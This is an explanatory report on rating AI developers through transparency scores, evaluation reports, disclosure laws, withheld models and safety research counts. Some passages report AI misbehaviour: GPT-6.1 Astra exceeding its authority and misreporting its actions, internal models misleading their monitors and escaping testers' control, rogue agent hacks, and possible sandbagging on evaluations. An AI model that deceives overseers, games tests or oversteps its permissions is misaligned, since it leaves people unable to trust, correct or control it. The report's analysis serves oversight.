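Changes in method explain much of the average's rise in 2024 and its sharp fall in 2025. (Wan and colleagues shorten the 2025 average to 40 in their abstract.) In 2024, companies wrote their own reports for the first time, and on average they made new information public on 16.6 indicators. In 2025, most of the indicators were new, and several of the old ones had become harder to meet, so Stanford University (2025) told readers to keep the change in criteria in mind.

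The set of companies also changed. Four were new in 2025: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and the image-model company Midjourney (14 each). The other nine averaged about 49, so excluding the new companies removes roughly half of the apparent fall. The comparison is still imperfect because five of the companies scored in 2024 were missing in 2025.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of wording can't explain. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven got lower scores. Mistral lost 37 points, but it wrote its own report in 2024, while the researchers wrote the 2025 one. Meta's loss of 29 points is harder to excuse because it submitted a report both times. IBM and Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, improved even though the test was harder.

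Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reports on its results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms selling to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

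The December 2025 edition is the most recent. Wan and colleagues published their paper on it in a journal in 2026, but no new scores have followed.

### What the scores measure

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. IBM met all 34 indicators about what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences this large mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

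Disclosure hurts some companies more than others. IBM said the 8-billion-parameter Granite model it described cost about $10 million in total. A frontier developer that has spent far more on a training run has more to lose by explaining it, and companies facing copyright lawsuits have a legal reason to keep quiet about training data. Among the companies scored, those whose models used the most computing power, according to outside estimates, were also the most secretive about it.

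A single total also hides the part of the score that matters most to someone worried about dangerous models. The table shows the percentage of indicators that IBM and six other companies met in each of four areas. The six are the companies in the 2025 edition that appear most often in safety ratings.

| Company | Data acquisition | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
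| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 26% | 32% | 37% |

This helps explain why two verdicts from December 2025 differed. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for "consistently high transparency in risk assessment", while the company scored 46 out of 100 on the transparency index. Anthropic published a lot about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about how it built the model. In the index, a point for disclosing water use counts as much as a point for reporting risk tests by the day of release, so a rater concerned with catastrophes should give the last two columns much more weight than the total.

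Companies also disclose more about their models' strengths than about their dangers. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because results about abilities help to sell a model, while results about risks may expose the company to lawsuits. An unflattering disclosure is therefore better evidence of honesty than a flattering one. When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on the LessWrong forum, one commenter suggested scoring companies on whether they report bad news about safety, such as failed research, as well as good news.

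### What a useful test report contains

The index records whether a company reported its risk tests, but a report can exist and still be of little use. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed after consulting 23 experts, is a checklist of what readers need in order to judge a test. It covers tests in which a model answers a set of questions relevant to chemical or biological weapons. A company following it would explain:

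- which danger the test concerns, what results would confirm or rule out that danger, and what a typical question looks like
- how many questions there were, who or what marked the answers, and how
- exactly which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance (called elicitation)
- the scores, their margin of error, and whether they changed under other conditions
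- how human experts did on the same questions, or why that comparison would not make sense
- what the company concluded, what would have proved it wrong, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the results make the industry look more open than it is. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the information, and no report gave any for the other seven. No company gave a sample question, full details of its elicitation, or concrete conditions under which its conclusion would be false.

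The omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly level with them on the rest. In one of those comparisons, the experts took a harder version of the test, so the comparison is loose and, if anything, favours the model.

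OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation that made the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden this improvement from readers of OpenAI's report.

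McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. A company could describe a weak test perfectly and score well, but a full report at least lets others point out that the test was weak.

### Whether the results support the conclusion

A harder test of a report is whether its evidence supports the company's claim that the model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed this test. For example, OpenAI had concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but not yet able to do so. But o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported for it, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered that test nearly too easy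 to be informative. OpenAI did not explain why these results meant that the model was still below the danger level, or what results would have changed its mind.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern for biological weapons. According to Stein-Perlman, the company mostly did not explain what its thresholds on particular tests meant, or which tests the decision depended on. Anthropic also emphasised that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

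Stein-Perlman also complains that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, and later recalculated it at about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised performance from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. A real attacker can also retry and adjust, so the higher figures are often closer to the danger the test is meant to measure.

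Stein-Perlman says he picked the worst elicitation examples he could find, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The conclusion of a badly argued report can also still be right. He accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, even though Meta's tests did not show this. But Reed and colleagues support his central criticism. They used a fixed checklist, had two analysts assess most of the tests independently, and invited the companies to object, and they too found that no company had stated concretely what would overturn its conclusions.

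Later criticism concerns tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that these tests are less reliable than system cards make them appear. Models probably recognise some tests as tests, and a model could deliberately do badly on tests of its ability to act covertly. Readers also need to know who any outside testers are. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting such details, found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

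### Late and missing system cards

A system card that appears weeks after the model cannot help anyone who used the model in the meantime. By then the company also has a reason to defend its decision to release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the first model card on 16 April. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August.

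OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. This is partly reasonable, since a small update to a well-tested model may not need a long report. But the company makes that decision itself, and outsiders cannot check it without the kind of information a card would contain. According to Reed and colleagues, some other developers had published no report on their flagship models, or had included too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison with STREAM. A report with so little about these tests is hardly more useful than no report to a reader concerned about chemical and biological dangers.

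### When secrecy may be the responsible choice

Raters disagree about whether some information should be public. The transparency index gives points for describing a model's architecture and training objectives, releasing training code, and describing the data well enough for others to reproduce it. By contrast, *What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) advised companies to share safety research but not to publish capabilities research, particularly on training, unless it improves safety. In the AI Lab Watch scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave 8% of the total weight to sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, but wrote that companies should "not share some capabilities research".

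Suppose a company discovers a training method that produces the same model for a tenth of the cost. Publishing the method and the code could raise the company's score in the transparency index. Stein-Perlman would probably rather the company kept the method secret, because every other developer, including the least careful, could use it to build more powerful models sooner. Someone who thinks it is more dangerous for a few companies to control the technology would want the method published. So would many academics, who cannot check a claim about training without knowing how the company trained the model.

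The two ratings can differ widely on the same company. On 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing risk information, close behind OpenAI's 32% and Anthropic's 35%. Five months later, xAI tied for last place in the transparency index. DeepSeek scored zero for risk information at AI Lab Watch, although it disclosed more about computing power than any company in the index except IBM and Writer. A rater who reports a single figure for "transparency" has to decide which kinds of information count, and should tell readers which ones.

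Both sides want companies to publish the results of risk tests, so they disagree less than they seem to. But some details of those tests are dangerous to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to consider withholding safety-critical data, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that might end up in training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the skill being tested.

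A company can withhold such details without asking the public to take its word. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in its report. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) similarly proposes publishing a small, safe part of a dangerous test and sharing more with governments, auditors and other laboratories. This makes it easier to tell whether a company is keeping details secret out of caution or for its own convenience. If a company withholds its biological test questions from the public but lets a government laboratory inspect them, it loses only the ability to hide a bad test.

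Companies may also claim that secrecy is necessary when a little openness would be harmless. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, some of them in response to requests made for the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. Wan and colleagues believe that this level of disclosure does little or no harm to security.

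### Disclosure required by law

Since 2025, governments have been turning some voluntary disclosures into legal duties. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes these duties, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the act.

| Law | What companies must publish | What they must give the authorities | Timing |
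|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework and similar model reports | Reports of serious incidents, usually within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
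| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks | Technical documentation on request; under the code, the full safety framework and model report for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework but requires the developer to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but must describe and justify the omissions and keep the full version for five years.

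These laws make disclosure more common but less useful as a guide to a company's character. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of that work may reflect concern for safety, but a company worried only about fines would have done much of it too.

A failure to publish, on the other hand, becomes more informative. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and 99% of the careful ones and 95% of the careless ones publish a report that the law requires. Publication is then almost no evidence of care, as with ethics principles, but a company that hasn't published has about an 83% chance of being careless (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01)). The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens with any requirement that nearly everyone meets.

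The laws still leave companies much choice about what to publish. SB 53 requires a summary of a company's risk assessments, but not a sample question, the scores of human experts or the result that would have changed the company's mind. A company that publishes these anyway is doing something that careless competitors can legally skip. In Europe, the fullest reports go to the regulator in confidence, so a rater working from public documents would mark down a company that gave the regulator a thorough account of its tests but published only a few pages.

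## Is withholding a dangerous model a sign of responsibility?

Sometimes a developer withholds a model entirely or chooses a limited release, which means giving the model only to selected users or blocking some of its abilities. This looks like better evidence of care than a pledge or a report, because the company gives up something it could have sold. But a company can also gain from withholding a model, and outsiders have argued about motives since the first well-known case in 2019.

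### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short piece of text with several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the full model, the training data or the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model instead. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam or abuse in bulk.

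OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but argued that withholding its own would initially limit how many organisations could publish one and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, as described in its report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters came out in February, May and August, and the full model followed nine months after the first announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged for four research groups to study the model and watched online forums where people had organised hate campaigns and spread disinformation.

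Some critics doubted the danger, or OpenAI's reasons for stressing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but it objected to hints of danger without evidence. Others accused the company of seeking hype, which a former OpenAI intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for full release. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that the public relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

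Researchers gathered some useful evidence during the nine months. A team at Cornell University showed people GPT-2 news stories that had been hand-picked for readability. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, close to the result for real *New York Times* articles. In a later test without hand-picking, going from 774 million parameters to the full model made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. So once the 774-million version was public, releasing the full model probably added less danger than its size suggested.

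OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If 1% of a million posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human-written ones. OpenAI thought that a working system would probably need accuracy of at least 99.9%.

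OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign on public forums that they had done it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could easily have missed skilled attackers such as governments. OpenAI attributed the discussion to media attention after its own announcement, so the warning may have interested some of the people it was worried about. These findings don't settle whether the decision was right, because the danger may have been small all along or the delay may have helped.

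Withholding GPT-2 could have worked only until others built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on secrecy.

### Limited and cancelled releases in 2026

The dangers that companies cited in 2026 were more serious than fake news. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. NDTV reports that in early April, Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of trusted organisations because it could expose those flaws to criminals. In June, the company publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards.

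Within days, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to suspend it, citing national security. NDTV gives a slightly different account, in which the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners by 12 June and lifted the ban on 30 June. In either version, Anthropic deserves no credit for caution, because it had decided to release the model and the government stopped it. Cases where the government makes a request, as when OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6, are harder to classify because the company could, at least in theory, have refused. A rater who counts withheld models therefore needs to know who made each decision.

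OpenAI relied mainly on blocking certain abilities when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, a limited number of organisations received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days. The model would refuse advanced requests, such as requests to write a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI planned to relax these limits gradually for vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak, so they could confirm flaws, analyse malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks.

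Within weeks, OpenAI had an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, designed to do more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, it announced that it was holding the update back. Beaumont's (2026) *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always report its actions accurately.

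OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) treats the earlier version as cancelled, but according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI said it had delayed the release to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

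Anthropic announced a different kind of delay on 30 November, moving the early training of its next model from November to January and pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its behaviour, and it was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. This was a precaution about a model that Anthropic had not yet trained, so there was no dangerous ability for outsiders to confirm.

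### Several motives for the same decision

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical company whose model was unusually good at finding software flaws, had given that model to only 30 large firms. Its managers might have feared what criminals would do with it, and might also have been short of computing power. Running a large model for millions of users takes many chips, and a company that doesn't have enough must ration access anyway, so it may be tempted to describe the rationing as caution. Outsiders rarely know how much spare capacity a company has, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

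Withholding can also be good publicity, because a developer that calls a model too dangerous to release is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. It can protect a commercial lead too, since competitors cannot study or imitate a model they cannot use, while Tarn's own engineers can use it to build the next one. Several of these motives can operate at once, and even the managers may not be sure which was decisive.

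### How to tell the motives apart

A company that defines in advance what would make a model too dangerous has less room to invent a danger when it is short of chips or wants attention. OpenAI had defined its Critical level before Astra reached it, which counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI itself judged that Astra had reached that level, so the definition alone does not show that the danger was real.

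Outside confirmation helps show whether a withheld model is dangerous, but some dangers are easier to confirm than others. If a company says its model has found a flaw in a browser, the browser's makers can check. Claims about how an unreleased model behaves are much harder to verify because, as Inc. Russia points out, companies keep the details of these models to themselves.

A real sacrifice is good evidence of caution, but outsiders can misjudge its size. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. He also called the company's recent delays costly. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. For a company worth about $1.3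 trillion, that is a gain of around $90 billion. Investors may have been reacting to other news, and a rise in share price doesn't rule out lost revenue. Still, a rater should look for evidence of lost sales or customers before concluding that a delay was expensive.

If the danger is misuse by criminals, a cautious company also has reason to give defenders a head start, so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI's Daybreak programme fits this pattern. But the few organisations a company trusts with access may also be good customers, so it matters whether the company chose them because they maintain widely used software or because they could pay.

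Finally, a company that is holding back a model until it is safe enough should be able to name its conditions for release. Otherwise, it can hold the model back for as long as that suits its business. In August 2019, OpenAI planned to release the full GPT-2 within a few months, and said the plan could change because of a partner's findings or if people used the 774-million-parameter version maliciously. Anthropic has been vaguer about its current delay, which it may extend if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

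### Models that stay inside the company

Withholding a model from the public can keep outsiders from misusing it. GPT-2 only produced text, so OpenAI's researchers could study it safely while keeping it from spammers. But withholding may do little good if a model ignores its instructions and the company goes on using it, because the model can do damage from inside the company. According to Standart, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played a major part in the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

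*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report a widening gap between the power of these models and human control over them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy their monitors, and that testers sometimes could not keep them under control. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check these claims. But an Anthropic spokesperson conceded the main point, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

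Unreleased models can also be very useful to their owners. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. A company that keeps such a model to itself gives up sales, but its researchers have a tool that competitors lack. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under consideration, in which companies would offer their most advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. They could then earn money from a model they had judged too dangerous for the public.

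A company gives better evidence of caution if it also restricts its own work, because this slows its research. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. It also introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff watch the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly if they detect a threat. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz) reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine models during training and internal use.

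Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. This gives staff some time to find problems before the model can influence its successors. But Amodei has proposed an industry-wide waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own trial.

### GPT-2 and GPT-6.1 Astra compared

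The table applies the same questions to two models that OpenAI withheld seven years apart.

| Question | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI state its criterion beforehand? | Only loosely. Its charter had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. | Unknown. It referred to a "bar", but it is unclear when it set this or what result would have passed. |
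| Did outsiders confirm the danger? | Partly. Partners found that readers believed the model's text, but only after OpenAI's decision. | Unknown. The reported problems come from internal tests. |
| Did holding back cost the company? | Unknown. | Probably, but the amount is unknown. GPT-6 Astra remained available. |
| Did internal use stop too? | No, but internal use posed little danger. | Unknown for this model. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. |
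| Did defenders get access? | Yes, through four research partnerships. | Unknown, and less relevant, because the danger was the model's own behaviour. |
| Did OpenAI name conditions for release? | Partly. It named events that could change its plan, but no measurable threshold. | Partly. It named the faults, but gave no new date. |

The answers for GPT-2 are reasonably consistent with caution, though OpenAI may have wanted publicity. Publicity is a less likely motive for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because the *Wall Street Journal* was first to report the decision and a company gains little from admitting that its new model exceeds its authority and misreports its work.

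A commercial motive is harder to rule out, because these faults also make the product worse. A business that asks a model to update its accounts does not want it to change other files and then lie about what it did. OpenAI could have held the model back for this reason alone, so we learn little from the case about what the company would do if safety and sales conflicted. Mythos Preview is a better test of Anthropic, since plenty of customers would have paid for the ability that made the model dangerous.

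### The case for open weights

Developers that release open weights question whether withholding is responsible at all. Mistral received an F in five of the six areas of the 2026 AI Safety Index and a D- in the other. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own, and said businesses that use its models can build in the safety controls that suit their circumstances. Mistral also sees a risk in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and it regards open models that anyone can examine as the check on their power.

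The objection about power is serious. When Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, everyone else had to accept its judgement about the danger and about who deserved protection first. Inviting outside testers only partly answers the objection, because the company usually chooses the testers too.

Openness may also help defenders, although the evidence from 2019 is mixed. The academics who built GROVER, a system that generates fake news, found that it could recognise text from its own family of models with 92% accuracy, and argued that releasing such models would help people defend against misuse. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because its researchers built better detectors from RoBERTa, which does not generate text, than from versions of GPT-2 of equivalent size. Defenders may therefore not have needed the dangerous model itself, at least for detecting generated text.

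Openness also explains only part of Mistral's grade. One indicator covers how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove them. A company that gives away its weights can hardly prevent such fine-tuning. But the Future of Life Institute also told Mistral to publish a safety framework and governance structure, and criticised its leaders for playing down the most serious risks. Mistral could address all of these points without closing its models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open weights, but both received a C- for current harms, while Mistral received an F.

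The main argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back once they are released. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer that keeps its model closed can still release it later, as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2.

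Waiting is valuable when a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model would help criminals do $10 billion of damage, and six months of testing would reveal and fix the problem. The expected damage from releasing the weights immediately is $500 million, so the tests are worthwhile even if the delay costs the public $100 million in lost benefits. But if a competitor is about to publish an equally dangerous model next month, most of the damage will happen anyway, and the delay may no longer be worth $100 million.

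OpenAI used similar reasoning in May 2019, when it released the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 partly because many others could already train something like it. The case for open weights is therefore strongest when a model adds little to what attackers can already download. A careful open-weights developer would measure how much the model adds before releasing it, and would test it with its safeguards removed because some users will remove them.

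## When does safety research count in a developer's favour?

AI developers invented many of the methods used to test models before release and to train them to refuse dangerous requests, and they cite this work as evidence of responsibility. It can be good evidence, because research costs money and other developers can often use the results. But companies decide what to call safety research, and some of it also improves their products. A rater therefore needs to know what the research achieved as well as how much was done.

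### Counting papers

Papers are the easiest kind of safety research to count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They included a paper if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and if the company had either put it on its website or employed its first author. They put each paper in the category that best fitted its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

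| Kind of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability: explaining what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness: keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Detecting or reducing attempts by models to gain power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
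| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Building misbehaving models on purpose, to study them | 1 |
| Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues show each company's totals only in a chart. In the text, they credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but that figure seems to predate a correction, which raised the total to 19.

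Counts like these depend heavily on where the researchers look. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, called counting papers crude, because it ignores quality and misses useful work never written up as a paper. In the replies, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said the study had missed about half of his company's interpretability output. Delaney explained that the search found only papers that had certain words in their titles or were linked from the company's website. The study also let each company decide what was a paper. It included Anthropic's short research updates, because Anthropic listed them as papers, but not DeepMind's blog posts, which Conmy considered comparable.

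Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much broader definition of safety that included bias, privacy and policy. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "fairness" and "evaluation", then had an OpenAI model decide which of the matching papers were about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. If three of a paper's four authors worked for a company, the company got credit for three-quarters of a paper.

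By this measure, safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities, but Anthropic and OpenAI had more citations for theirs. The table shows Strauss and colleagues' figures for the companies' overall output on generative AI.

| Company | Citations per paper | Papers | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
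| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |

A few famous papers can dominate citation counts, so the counts correct for quality less well than they seem to. The dataset appears to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Meta's figures are probably also too low, because the researchers did not collect papers from its website.

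Another way to count is to credit a company with every paper that has an employee among its authors. By this count, Google DeepMind contributed to 107 of the safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI to 74 and Anthropic to 51. But Google DeepMind led the work on only 42 of its papers. This method rewards a company for helping outside researchers, and it also gives full credit for a minor role.

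### The share of research that is about safety

A large company can publish more safety papers than a small one while caring less about safety, so some raters prefer to look at the share of each company's research that is about safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, gave a language model the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and asked how likely each was to be about safety. Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's had risen. Finke concluded that someone judging the two companies only by their recent output might rank them equally.

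That conclusion is weak. Commenters on the forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the study did not cover. They also objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers the share of its research that counts as safety but is not evidence about the priorities of the teams that build its most advanced models.

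Suppose a company has 100 research projects, of which 20 are about safety. It publishes all 20 of those and only five of the rest, so safety makes up 80% of its publications. The next year, it publishes all 20 safety projects again, along with 20 of the others, perhaps to attract customers. The safety share falls to 50%, although nobody has moved to a different project.

### Staff and use in products

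Staff numbers would better reflect what a company does, because they include people whose work isn't published. That made Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to move more than 100 employees from model-building to safety and security informative. But companies can easily change job titles, and an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for malware could belong to a safety team in one company and a product team in another.

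A rater could also ask whether the company uses its research in its products. A method for catching deceptive models does nothing for the public if the company never applies it to the models it sells. Use in products is direct evidence that the research matters, though this test favours methods that customers like. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do less research on power-seeking, partly because a model that avoids gaining resources or pursuing goals persistently may be less useful for jobs such as managing a supply chain. They also identify three areas that companies have neglected and have little reason to take up: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and models deliberately made to misbehave. A company that pays for such work gives better evidence of its motives than one that makes its chatbot more polite, even if the second company's work prevents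 more harm this year.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Computing power is attractive as a measure because researchers inside a company compete for it. In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

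OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of its budget, as some people thought, and the company kept acquiring more computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that its computing power tripled every year. After four years it would have 81 times as much, and 20% of the original amount would be about 0.25% of the total. Any fast-growing company could keep such a promise while devoting a shrinking share of its resources to safety.

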